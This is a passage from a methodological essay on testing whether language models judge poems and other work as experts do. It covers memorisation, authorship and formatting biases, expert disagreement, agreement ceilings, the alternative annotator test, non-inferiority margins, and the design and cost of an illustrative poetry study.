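A better-controlled study shows that a model can predict experts' decisions without remembering them. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, review papers in the versions presented at finance conferences in 2024. When asked whether each paper had since been published, GPT-4o answered that it didn't know for 90% of them, even when given the authors' names. Papers that it scored one standard deviation higher were still 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance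 journals within two years, after adjustment for the authors' reputations.

The size of that effect is uncertain because only about 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. So even with memory largely ruled out, a model may match experts on one aspect of quality and not on another.

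### How to avoid familiar works

Unpublished works are the safest. Researchers can commission new poems or ask poets for work they haven't yet sent out. A poet's unpublished work may be weaker than their published work, but this matters little when a live panel scores every poem. Researchers also need to make sure the company running the model won't train on the poems before the study ends.

Works published after the model's training data ends are the next best choice, provided the model can't search the web. Even then, an earlier draft may have been online for years.

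If older works are unavoidable, researchers can test whether the model recognizes them. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, gave models only a paper's title and asked for its methods and findings. It excluded a paper if any of the idea-generating models could describe it too well. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested separately whether a model recalled a paper and whether it could state the result. Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers but didn't give the right result for any of them. For poems, researchers could test whether the model recognizes the poem and whether it can identify where the poem appeared or what prizes it won.

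Asking a model to recite a poem is not enough to tell whether it already knows the poem. *GhazalBench* (Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 the first line of couplets by the Persian poet Saadi. The model supplied the second line only 2.6% of the time, but picked it from three options 85.5% of the time. It may have made some of those choices by matching meaning or style, but the gap is large enough that a recitation test would probably miss many familiar poems.

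It's still unclear how much familiarity with a work changes a model's judgement of it. In *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, models identified the forms of poems from print-only books about as well as those of poems available online, but naming a form is a different task from judging quality. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) found no advantage from memorised papers, but it tested models on generating research ideas.

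A direct test of whether familiarity raises scores could use poems first published in 2025 and similar poems that remain unpublished. A model trained before 2025 and a newer one would rate both sets. If the newer model scored the published poems higher than the older model did, but not the unpublished ones, familiarity would be the likely reason.

### Names and filenames

An unpublished work can still carry clues to its author. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to give the writing in four unpublished documents a mark out of 10. Popov gave each document six filenames, such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT", and each model marked every version 152 times.

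Labelling a document as AI-written changed its mark by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. But changing the filename of one document changed Claude's average mark by as much as 0.85 points, nearly half the gap between the best and worst documents. The direction also varied between documents. Gemini marked "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on one document and 0.35 points below on another, so the average difference was close to zero.

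Other studies disagree about how much an author's identity matters. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), revealing who wrote a manuscript cut a model reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two other models and found no significant difference between prestigious, obscure and hidden authors. The effect depends on the model and the text, and hiding names is easy, so researchers should identify every work by a neutral code, such as "poem 17".

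### Length, formatting and style

Surface cues such as spelling, length and layout often differ between professionals' and beginners' work, so a model can agree with experts for the wrong reason.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the effect of two such cues using pairs of chatbot answers. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other had formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the other set, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. The table gives the share of pairs in which a judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no preference.

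| Model judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People may like formatting too, so Soumik had two annotators judge 30 of the formatted pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A cue such as formatting is a problem only if the model responds to it differently from the experts.

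Researchers can deal with surface cues by *matching*, or choosing works that are alike in length, layout and spelling. But matching on averages may not be enough. *Beyond Correctness* excluded pairs of texts with large differences in length, yet the lengths of the preferred English texts still varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the longest texts were probably mostly preferred. A simple check is how often a rule such as "pick the longer text" agrees with the experts. If the rule agrees 60% of the time, a model's 62% agreement is very weak evidence that it can judge work as experts do.

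Matching can also remove real differences in quality. When Soumik cut off the end of an answer, all five models correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A poem's line breaks are part of its craft, and its unusual spelling may be too.

*Editing* avoids this problem by changing one feature of a work and keeping the original for comparison. The spelling test proposed earlier for the forum poems is one example, but experts should also rate both versions, with each expert seeing only one. If correcting the spelling raises the experts' average rating by half a point and the model's by three points, the model is giving spelling too much weight.

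Moëll edited five literary passages in this way. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered DeepSeek R1's scores by only 0.4 points out of 10, while simplifying the sentence structure lowered them by 2.8 and making the voice more generic lowered them by 2.3. The scores evidently didn't depend only on difficult words. But no experts rated the edited passages, so we can't tell whether the scores fell by the right amount.

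Fashionable style is harder to edit, since turning a rhymed poem into free verse makes it a different poem. It is better to choose works that break the usual link between style and expertise, such as rhymed poems by professionals and free verse by beginners. If the model still agrees with the experts on these, it can't just be rewarding free verse.

A few deliberately ruined works are also worth including. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) paired short stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every model nearly always chose the real story when asked which text was "better", but one model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time when asked which was "more creative". The models were small (7 billion parameters), and current ones would probably do much better. Still, the check takes little effort and can expose a badly worded question before the experts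 begin.

### Human and AI works

A study should include works by professionals, competent amateurs, beginners and AI. Competent amateurs are easy to leave out, but they probably write many of the borderline submissions, which an editor would most want help judging.

A judge can be accurate on one of these groups and biased on another. Suppose experts give four human stories 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a model gives them the same marks. The experts give four AI stories 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the model gives them 5, 6, 7 and 8. The model's correlation with the experts is 1 within each group but only 0.41 over all eight stories.

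Researchers need to report the correlation for each group, the overall correlation, and the average difference between the model's marks and the experts' for each group. The group correlations alone would not show the three extra marks for AI work, and the overall correlation alone would not show how well the model ranks work within each group.

The AI works should come from several models, including the judge's own family, so that researchers can check for self-preference. They should also include more than one kind of AI writing, because the trained writers described in an earlier section disliked prose from prompted models but preferred prose from fine-tuned ones. Quality should vary within every group. If all the AI works are poor and all the professional works are good, the judge could score well just by detecting AI text.

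Blinding is especially important when a set mixes human and AI works. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people and 13 models compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions and chose which better matched a given style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels shown | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
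| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Models with no overall preference for either writer strongly favoured whichever passage had the human label. A study that showed judges the labels would therefore measure their attitudes to AI as well as their judgement of the writing.

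### Works that divide experts and lay raters

The set should include enough works that experts and lay raters judge differently to show whose standard the model follows. Difficult contemporary poems and smooth, accessible AI-written ones are good candidates. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants rated AI-written poems at 5.30 out of 7 and human ones at 4.18. Trained writers might well rate the human poems higher.

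A small pilot with lay raters and experts from outside the main panel can help to identify works that divide the two groups. The main panel must then rate these works afresh, because some will have divided the pilot groups only by chance, and the gap on those will shrink when new people rate them. Researchers should also report results for the disputed works separately, because a set with many of them will make agreement look lower than it would be on ordinary submissions.

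### Keeping test works apart

Researchers usually try several prompts or rubrics before they settle on one. If they choose the version that agrees best with the experts on the test works, part of that agreement will be luck. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 pairs of poems, and every prompt is no better than a coin toss. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of them will agree with the experts on about 63% of the pairs, on average.

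Researchers should tune the judge on one set of works and test it on another. *Priced Guidance* used 40 papers for development and 87 for testing, with no overlap. Researchers should also use the tuning set to choose the rating scale and any example works in the prompt.

The tuning and test sets can be too similar even if they share no works. If both contain poems by the same poet, the judge may do well because the researchers tuned it to that poet's style, so all of a poet's work should go into one set. The same applies to works by one AI model, at least when the aim is to show that the judge can assess work by models absent from the tuning set.

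The experts can overlap as well. A rubric tuned to ten poets' ratings may fit those poets' habits, and testing it on new poems with the same ten poets would not reveal this. So at least some of the experts who rate the test works should be new.

The test set is also valid for only one test. If researchers rewrite the prompt after a poor result and run the test again, they have started tuning on the test works and need a new set.

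## How close must the model come when experts disagree with each other?

A model can't agree with every expert on a panel if the experts disagree, so researchers have to decide how much agreement to require. The right amount depends on why the experts disagree and on whether researchers compare the model with individual experts or with the panel's average.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement is error. An expert who is tired or misreads a line might give a poem 4 out of 10 today and 6 next month. Averaging the experts' scores removes much of this error, because different experts rarely make the same mistake on the same poem.

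Experts also differ in severity, so one may always give lower marks than another but rank the poems in the same order.

Experts may also disagree because they hold different standards. A poet who values formal control and a poet who values risk will rank some poems differently however carefully they read. Averaging their marks produces a compromise that both may reject.

The Thai bar exam study shows how much a difference in standards can affect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 when Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out the strict examiner, but 0.22 when they left out one of the two lenient examiners. The gap came from the disputed answers that the marking rules don't cover, not from carelessness.

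Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a model imitate experts one at a time. Nine people from language-technology research and the IT industry had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. With no examples to learn from, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The team then tried three ways of adapting the model to each expert. With the best method for each person, accuracy ranged from 23% to 46%.

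The model matched one expert only 9% of the time at the start, but eventually matched that expert better than any other, at 46%. A poor initial match may therefore mean only that the expert uses the scale differently, not that their judgement is hard to learn.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria. One of the three methods, called model editing, makes small targeted changes inside a model. Adding an expert's written criteria to the information used for editing lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one. They suggest that much expert judgement is hard to put into words, and note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. A larger model might have made better use of the criteria.

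The team concludes that researchers shouldn't always treat expert disagreement as noise. That seems right, but the low accuracies don't show how much of it is noise. If an expert would give the same work a different score on a second reading, even a model that applied that expert's standard perfectly would often fail to match the expert's score. Having the same experts rate the same works again, as the section on panels suggested, would help to separate noise from real differences between experts.

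### The averaging mistake

The most common mistake in this kind of study is to compare how closely the model agrees with a panel's average to how closely two experts agree with each other. An average is much easier to agree with because the experts' errors partly cancel out.

The ten poets from the 2008 study are a good example. The reliability of one poet's ratings was 0.33, so two poets would correlate at about 0.33. The correlation between one expert and the average of k others is:

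r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Here r is the reliability of a single expert. For one poet and the other nine, the formula gives 0.33 × √(9 / 3.64), or 0.52.

If a model applied the poets' shared standard without error, its correlation with their average would be the square root of that average's reliability. For ten poets the reliability is 0.83, so the correlation would be 0.91. It falls short of 1 only because the poets' average contains some error.

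| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One poet and another poet | 0.33 |
| One poet and the average of the other nine | 0.52 |
| A perfect reader of the shared standard and one poet | 0.57 |
| A perfect reader of the shared standard and the average of all ten | 0.91 |

Suppose a model correlates at 0.45 with the average of nine poets. It is worse than a poet, who would correlate with that average at 0.52. The model looks better only if its 0.45 is compared with 0.33, the correlation between two single poets. Its own correlation with a single poet would be only about 0.29.

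The fair bar for the model's correlation with the panel's average is therefore 0.52. Strictly, researchers should compare the model and each expert with the same average, that of the other experts. This hardly matters with ten experts. With three, a model as good as one expert would correlate at 0.44 with the average of all three, while each expert would correlate at 0.40 with the average of the other two, so the model would look slightly better than the experts.

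Researchers call both 0.52 and 0.91 a "ceiling", which causes confusion. A model can exceed the first by making fewer errors than a single expert. If the experts share one standard and their errors are independent, it can exceed the second only by luck. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both kinds of ceiling side by side, which is good practice.

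The formulas work well on real ratings. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of people speaking a second language. The reliability of one rater was 0.37, which gave a predicted correlation of 0.60 between one rater and the consensus. The measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect scorer would have correlated with the consensus at 0.99.

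A model that falls between the two ceilings predicts the panel's view better than one expert does, and researchers can express its value as a number of experts. The average of two poets would correlate with the average of nine others at about 0.64, and the average of three poets at about 0.70, so a model that reached 0.64 would be as informative as two poets. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic ratings, similarly compares its model with averages of two and three human raters.

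### Two studies with too low a bar

In the study of management advice, pairs of the 16 experts correlated at only 0.16. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* uses this figure as the benchmark for the model's correlation with the average of all 16. The benchmark should have been one expert's correlation with the average of the other 15, which is about 0.34 by the formula, more than twice as high.

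In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a milder version of the mistake. They compared their model judges with the majority verdict of five experts and found kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, which they note were within the range for pairs of experts. The judges may well be good, but the kappas may also be high partly because a majority verdict is less noisy than a single expert's.

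Suppose five experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree 74.5% of the time. Their majority is right 97% of the time, so a model that is right only 80% of the time agrees with the majority on 78% of questions. Comparing 78% with 74.5% makes the model look better than the experts, although it makes more errors than any of them. A sixth expert as accurate as the others would agree with the majority 83% of the time.

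### 68% against 58%

*The Alien Space of Science* avoids the mistake in its main comparison because both figures measure agreement with single experts. Its model judge agreed with single experts on 68% of their judgments about research reports, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The fair standard for the model is therefore 58%, which it exceeded.

The model's score was also close to the highest possible. Fifty people took part, with five judging each of ten pairs of reports. That gives 100 comparisons between two people who judged the same pair, and the two agreed in 58 of them. A judge could do no better than always siding with the majority, which would have meant agreeing with 72% to 78% of the individual choices, depending on how the votes split.

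The model also chose the majority's favourite in 8 of the 10 pairs, but this 80% isn't comparable with the 58%, because an expert would agree with a majority more often than with another single expert. Suppose that in each pair, 70% of all experts would prefer one report to the other. Two experts would then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while another expert would agree with the majority of five about 63% of the time. That expert would have almost a one in four chance of matching the majority in at least 8 of 10 pairs, so this result is weak evidence that the model does better than an expert.

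The study therefore made the right comparison but, as the section on panels noted, had too few reports to settle it.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a pass-or-fail test for models. Other researchers have begun to adopt it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, uses it as the main criterion for deciding whether a model can replace a human grader.

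The test has six steps:

1. Leave one expert out of the panel.
2. For each work, measure how close the model's rating is to the remaining experts' ratings, and do the same for the expert who was left out. For labels such as "accept" and "reject", closeness is the share of the remaining experts who chose the same label. For marks, it depends on the distance from their marks.
3. Work out the share of works on which the model was at least as close as the expert, and the share on which the expert was at least as close as the model. A tie counts towards both.
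4. Use a t-test to check whether the model's share is higher than the expert's share minus an allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every expert, and correct for the number of tests, since more tests mean more chances of a lucky win.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the experts.

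Suppose that in one comparison, the expert is closer to the rest of the panel on 38% of the works, the model is closer on 30%, and they tie on 32%. The expert's share is 70% and the model's is 62%, so the expert leads by 0.08. The test statistic is:

t = (expert's lead − allowance) / (standard deviation / √number of works)

The standard deviation is about 0.82. With 100 works and an allowance of 0.2, t is (0.08 − 0.2) / 0.082, or about −1.5. The p-value is about 0.07, so the model doesn't win. With 200 works and the same percentages, t is about −2.1 and the p-value is about 0.02, so the model wins.

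This p-value is before the correction in step 5. If a panel had three experts and all three comparisons gave this result, the model would still beat every expert after the correction and pass the test. With ten experts, this would take about 220 works. In both cases, the model would pass even though every expert was closer to the rest of the panel more often than the model was.

### Is an allowance of 0.2 defensible?

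Some allowance is necessary. Without one, the model would have to be clearly closer to the panel than the expert was, so a model exactly as good as the expert would win only about 5% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues justify the size of the allowance mainly on the grounds that experts are expensive and hard to find, so a slightly worse judge may still be worth having. In their tests, nearly every model passed on nearly every set of works when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05, so they looked for suitable values in between. They accept any value that researchers can justify, and recommend zero for studies of whether a model outperforms people.

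Saving money is a good reason to use a cheaper judge, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. A company that sorts thousands of product descriptions may reasonably accept a model that is somewhat worse than its staff. If a researcher sets an allowance of 0.2 because the model is cheaper, and the model passes, the researcher has shown that it is good enough for the price, but not that it judges as well as an expert.

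The suggested values also make it easier for a model to qualify as a substitute for a physician than for a crowdworker, which is odd because the claim about the physician is more demanding. In the worked example, the model wins against an expert in a study of 200 works. With the same percentages and the crowdworker allowance of 0.1, the study would need more than 4,500 works for the model to win.

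The guidance also conflicts with itself in creative fields. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for trusted experts but 0.1 or less when raters agree poorly, and both recommendations apply to poets, who are experts but agree poorly.

The test also counts only how often the model is closer, not by how much, so a model that is slightly closer on most works and badly wrong on a few can pass. A model that hardly discriminates between works can also pass if most of them deserve the same mark. In one set of news summaries, 89% of the experts' marks for consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed the test for consistency, even though its scores over the whole set correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues noticed this and suggest giving more weight to the rarer marks.

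They also propose a way to compare models, the *average advantage probability*, which is the average share of works on which the model is at least as close as the expert. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) relies on it because its 288 raters judged only ten pairs each, too few for the pass-or-fail test to be informative. The measure is easy to misread on its own. In the worked example it is 62%, which seems to favor the model, but the expert's own figure is 70%, so researchers should always report both.

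### Fixing a margin in advance

Some studies set no allowance and treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that model and experts are equivalent. *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) finds no significant difference between a model judge and human evaluators in 14 of 15 tests and concludes that their evaluations are statistically equivalent. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, so researchers could validate a poor judge this way by testing it on very few works.

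The paper makes this worse by using McNemar's test, which compares how often the model accepts an answer that a person rejects with how often the reverse happens. If the model and the person disagree on 40 answers out of 100, 20 in each direction, the test finds no difference.

A *non-inferiority test* requires evidence that the model is worse than an expert by less than a set amount, called the *margin*. Researchers choose the margin first, then estimate the difference between the model and the experts with a confidence interval. They accept the model only if the interval rules out a shortfall as large as the margin.

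Suppose experts correlate with each other at 0.33, and the researchers decide that the model's correlation with single experts may be at most 0.05 lower. If the model reaches 0.31, the difference is −0.02. If the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to +0.06, the study is inconclusive, because the model could be 0.10 worse. If it runs from −0.04 to 0.00, the model passes, though it is probably slightly worse. The researchers could claim that the model is better than an expert only if the whole interval were above zero.

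The alternative annotator test is a non-inferiority test, so the dispute is over the size of the margin. The margin should depend on how much a worse judge would harm the people who rely on it. A magazine could ask its editors how many good poems they would accept losing, and a hospital could ask how many unsafe answers it could tolerate. If the lay group from the same study would also pass, the margin is too wide. Researchers should fix and publish the margin before they see the model's ratings, so that they can't choose one to fit the results.

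*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a different rule. After a first check on correlation, it counts a model as human-like if the model's average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people (0.80). Adding one erratic rater increases the standard deviation, which makes the rule easier to meet.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror have since helped to develop a second test, mainly because the older one needs the same people to rate every work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) takes random panels of three raters, replaces one person's rating of each work with the model's, and measures how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. Instead of a fixed allowance, it uses a margin that depends on how much people disagree. By default, the model may increase the disagreement, measured as 1 minus alpha, by at most 10%.

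This margin is strict when experts agree closely and looser when they don't. It would let an alpha of 0.80 fall to 0.78, and an alpha of 0.33 fall to 0.26. The model's own agreement with the experts can fall further than the panel's alpha, because one of the three pairs on each panel still consists of two experts. In the second case, the model's agreement with a single expert would be only about 0.23. In a field like poetry, the model could therefore pass with clearly lower agreement than an expert has, provided the study was large enough.

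*DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests a system for writing research surveys, also replaces an expert with the model. It repeats the comparison with a rater who answers at random, which usefully shows how far agreement falls when the replacement knows nothing.

Omar and colleagues tested their method on one set of images with known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. In simulations, though, a model that answered at random could pass when people's alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

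They also ran it with 18 models on 20 sets of works. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of cases. Counting the best of several prompts for each model raised this to 47%. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which used the older test on students' answers in economics and medicine, shows a bigger gap. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of the 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of all combinations passed. With about 56 combinations per criterion, some probably passed by chance. Researchers should choose one model and one prompt before the test, as recommended in the previous section.

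### When experts hold different standards

All these tests reward a model for agreeing with the panel's shared view. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label or the average mark. If a panel contains seven poets from one school and three from another, a model that judges as the larger group does will do well, even if the smaller group would find its judgments useless. Omar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, where a model that followed the larger group usually passed and one that followed a much smaller group rarely did.

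One proposal is to run the test separately for each group. In a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when all the raters were pooled. Only one of the four passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The same approach would work for schools of poetry or types of hospital. Each group would need at least three experts, and researchers would have to define the groups before seeing the ratings.

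If no shared standard exists, researchers can still make a narrower claim, such as that the model judges poems as formalist poets do.

### Other works and other experts

A study would have given different figures with a different sample of works or experts. Researchers usually estimate this uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They draw thousands of new samples from their own data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result for each one. The range containing the middle 95% of these results is the 95% confidence interval.

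Many studies resample only the works, so their confidence intervals show how the result might change if the same experts judged other works. But "the model judges as well as a poet" is a claim about poets in general, so researchers need to resample the experts too.

In the Thai study, agreement among the examiners depended more on which examiners were included than on which answers they graded. Their alpha ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 when Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out one answer at a time, a much narrower range than when they left out one examiner at a time.

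*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports results for each expert separately. Two researchers with chemistry expertise and two model judges scored how well ten AI systems reasoned about experiments. On predicting results, the models' scores correlated with the two experts' at 0.86 and 0.92, close to the correlation of 0.94 between the experts themselves. On designing experiments, the correlations were 0.82 with one expert and 0.58 with the other, and the interval for the lower figure ran from −0.12 to 0.88. Kuroki and colleagues sensibly treat the design result as only suggestive. All these correlations are for the ten systems' average scores, so they are weak evidence of agreement on single pieces of reasoning. With only two experts, nobody can tell which of them is more typical.

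More works can't make up for too few experts. Suppose a study with three experts finds that the model's correlation with the rest of the panel is 0.10 higher than one expert's, 0.02 higher than another's and 0.09 lower than the third's. The average lead is 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval for experts in general runs from about −0.23 to +0.25, even if the study had enough works to make each figure exact. With ten experts who varied as much, the interval would extend about 0.07 either side of the average. These intervals are approximate because the comparisons share most of the same panel and so aren't fully independent.

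A bootstrap that resamples experts can draw the same expert twice. That expert agrees perfectly with their own copy, so researchers must leave such pairs out. They should also calculate the model's agreement and the experts' agreement on the same sample each time and record the difference, because an unusually easy set of works raises both. With three experts, only ten different panels are possible, so the interval will usually be too narrow. In that case, it is better to show the result for each expert and limit the claim to those three people.

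### Severity and grave errors

A correlation doesn't measure how harshly a judge marks, so researchers should also report the model's average mark next to each expert's. If ten experts' averages range from 4.5 to 6 and the model's average is 7.5, the model is more lenient than all of them. An editor who accepts every poem marked 7 or higher would probably accept more poems using the model's marks. If the gap is about the same for all works, researchers can estimate it on the tuning works and subtract it from the model's marks.

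Noise in human ratings can explain a low correlation between a model and experts, but not a gap in severity. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audited model judges that rate AI's work on tasks from different occupations. The workers' average ratings for each occupation had an estimated reliability of only 0.09. Even ratings that matched the workers' shared view exactly would have correlated with these averages at only about 0.30, so a low correlation is weak evidence about the model. But random errors are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, so they don't make a whole panel look strict.

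Leniency can also be a sign that a judge is missing serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had GPT-4o mark AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave every answer a higher mark than the exam committee did. The two gave similar marks for style and language but differed on legal content, where the committee listed many weaknesses that GPT-4o mostly overlooked. Subtracting a few marks from every answer would not have fixed this, because GPT-4o also failed to separate the much better answers from the much worse ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

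High average agreement can almost completely hide rare but serious errors. Suppose experts judge 200 medical answers and find 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable, including 6 that could seriously harm a patient. A model that accepts those 6 but agrees with the experts on the other 194 has 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. It would pass any of the tests in this section, but no hospital should use it, because it accepted every answer that could cause serious harm.

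Researchers need to report grave errors separately, using a definition the experts agree on beforehand. They also need enough dangerous answers to measure how often the model misses them. If a model catches all 6 dangerous answers, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%. If it catches all 60, the rate is unlikely to be above 5%. Experts miss dangerous answers too, so the study should count how often each expert accepted an answer that the others called dangerous, and hold the model to that rate as well.

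## What would a complete study look like, and what would it cost?

Suppose researchers want to know whether current models judge short English poems as professional poets do. The study below is imaginary, and its numbers are illustrative. Poetry is a fairly simple example because a bad verdict on a poem rarely hurts anyone, so the researchers don't need to count dangerous errors separately.

### The poems and the raters

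The team collects 150 unpublished poems: 40 by published poets, 40 by competent amateurs, 30 by beginners and 40 by several AI models. Professional poets sometimes share unpublished work with researchers. Five senior Chinese poets each supplied eight unpublished poems for *Poller* (2026), a study of models and the understanding of poetry. But with only five poets, a model that suited one poet's style would have an advantage on eight poems. Collecting two poems each from 20 published poets would reduce that risk.

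The panel consists of 12 published poets or editors from several schools of poetry, none of whom wrote any of the poems. Three current models and a lay group rate the same poems. If the raters agree as closely as those in the 2008 study of short poems did, the average of the 12 poets' ratings will have a reliability of 0.86. Matching that would take about 43 lay raters, so the team recruits 45.

### From the plan to the published ratings

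Before collecting any ratings, the team publishes a plan, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for their study of imitated authors. The plan names one main measure. For each poet, the team correlates the poet's ratings and the model's ratings separately with the average ratings of the other eleven poets, then subtracts the poet's correlation from the model's. The main measure is the average of these 12 differences.

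Based on the 2008 figures, one poet would correlate with the other eleven at about 0.53. Under the plan, the model passes only if the confidence interval rules out a shortfall of 0.10 or more from a poet's correlation. The lay group's average would correlate with the panel at about 0.2, so it would fail, as it should. The plan also names one of the three models as the main candidate.

The team next runs a pilot with 40 other poems, three poets from outside the panel and 15 lay raters. They use it to check whether two minutes a poem is realistic and to settle the prompt, the rating scale and the number of poems in a batch. Batch size matters because a model may not finish a long list. Sawicki and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually failed to rank 90 poems, but ranked 30 in 17 of 20 attempts and 15 every time. Current models can probably handle more, and the pilot would show how many. The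 team then adds the final prompt to the plan and stops changing it.

In the main study, each expert rates ten mixed batches of 15 poems over several supervised sessions, in a random order that differs between experts. An eleventh batch repeats 15 earlier poems to measure each expert's consistency. The experts and the models answer the same open question, such as "How good is this poem?", and rate batches of the same size. Each model rates the poems ten times, in new random batches each time, and the team averages its scores. The study tests these averaged scores, so a pass wouldn't validate scores from a single run.

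When all the ratings are in, the experts explain a few of them. The team calculates the main measure, then the correlations within each group of poems, each model's leniency towards AI poems and its agreement with the lay group. The team publishes every individual rating without the raters' names, along with the prompt, the exact model versions and the models' scores.

### The cost

At two minutes a poem, each expert needs five hours for the 150 poems, and the panel needs 60 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that costs $6,000. The repeated batch and the explanations add about an hour per expert, bringing the panel's total to $7,200.

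Studies have paid experts at very different rates. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their trained writers $75 to compare ten pairs of passages for quality. Szymanski and colleagues gave each dietitian and psychologist a $75 gift card for a survey of 25 questions. *iRULER* (2026), which tests a tool for revising writing, paid each expert English tutor $70.50 to rate 60 short essays. The table shows what 12 experts rating 150 poems would cost at each rate.

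| Source of the rate | Fee per item | Cost of 1,800 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | $7.50 | $13,500 |
| Illustration ($100 an hour) | $3.33 | $6,000 |
| Szymanski and colleagues | $3.00 | $5,400 |
| *iRULER* | $1.18 | $2,115 |

For each comparison, the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study read two passages of up to 450 words and justified their choice in two or three sentences, which takes much longer than rating a short poem. An hourly rate of $100 therefore seems reasonable, though well-known poets might want more.

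The lay group costs about $3,700, with each member working 5.5 hours at $15 an hour, the rate Chakrabarty and colleagues paid general readers. The study and its pilot together need 50 poems by published poets at $75 each and 90 by other people at $20 each, which cost $5,550 in total. The pilot's raters cost $700, and running the models costs perhaps $100. The total is about $17,250, not counting the researchers' own time, and less than half of it goes to the experts.

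### How precise would the result be?

The usual confidence interval for a correlation relies on *Fisher's transformation*. It converts a correlation r into a number z whose uncertainty depends only on the number of works, n:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

95% interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

Suppose a model correlates with the panel's average at 0.52. Then z is 0.576, and with 150 poems its interval runs from 0.415 to 0.738, which converts back to correlations of about 0.39 to 0.63. A typical poet on the panel has a correlation of 0.53, so the model could be much worse than that poet or somewhat better. Even with 600 poems, the interval would run from 0.46 to 0.58.

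The main measure is slightly more precise, because it compares the model and the poets on the same poems. But for a model exactly as good as one poet, the interval would still extend about 0.11 on either side of the estimate, and accounting for the choice of experts would widen it. With a margin of 0.10, such a model would pass only about 44% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 360 poems.

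The team could get partway there without paying for more of the experts' time. If each poet rated 150 of the 360 poems, every poem would have five ratings, and the model's chance of passing would be about 60%. But the team would have to find another 210 poems.

A study with 150 poems can therefore identify a poor judge or an excellent one, but it may well be inconclusive about a model that is as good as one poet. A model as informative as two poets would correlate with the panel at about 0.65 and would nearly always pass.

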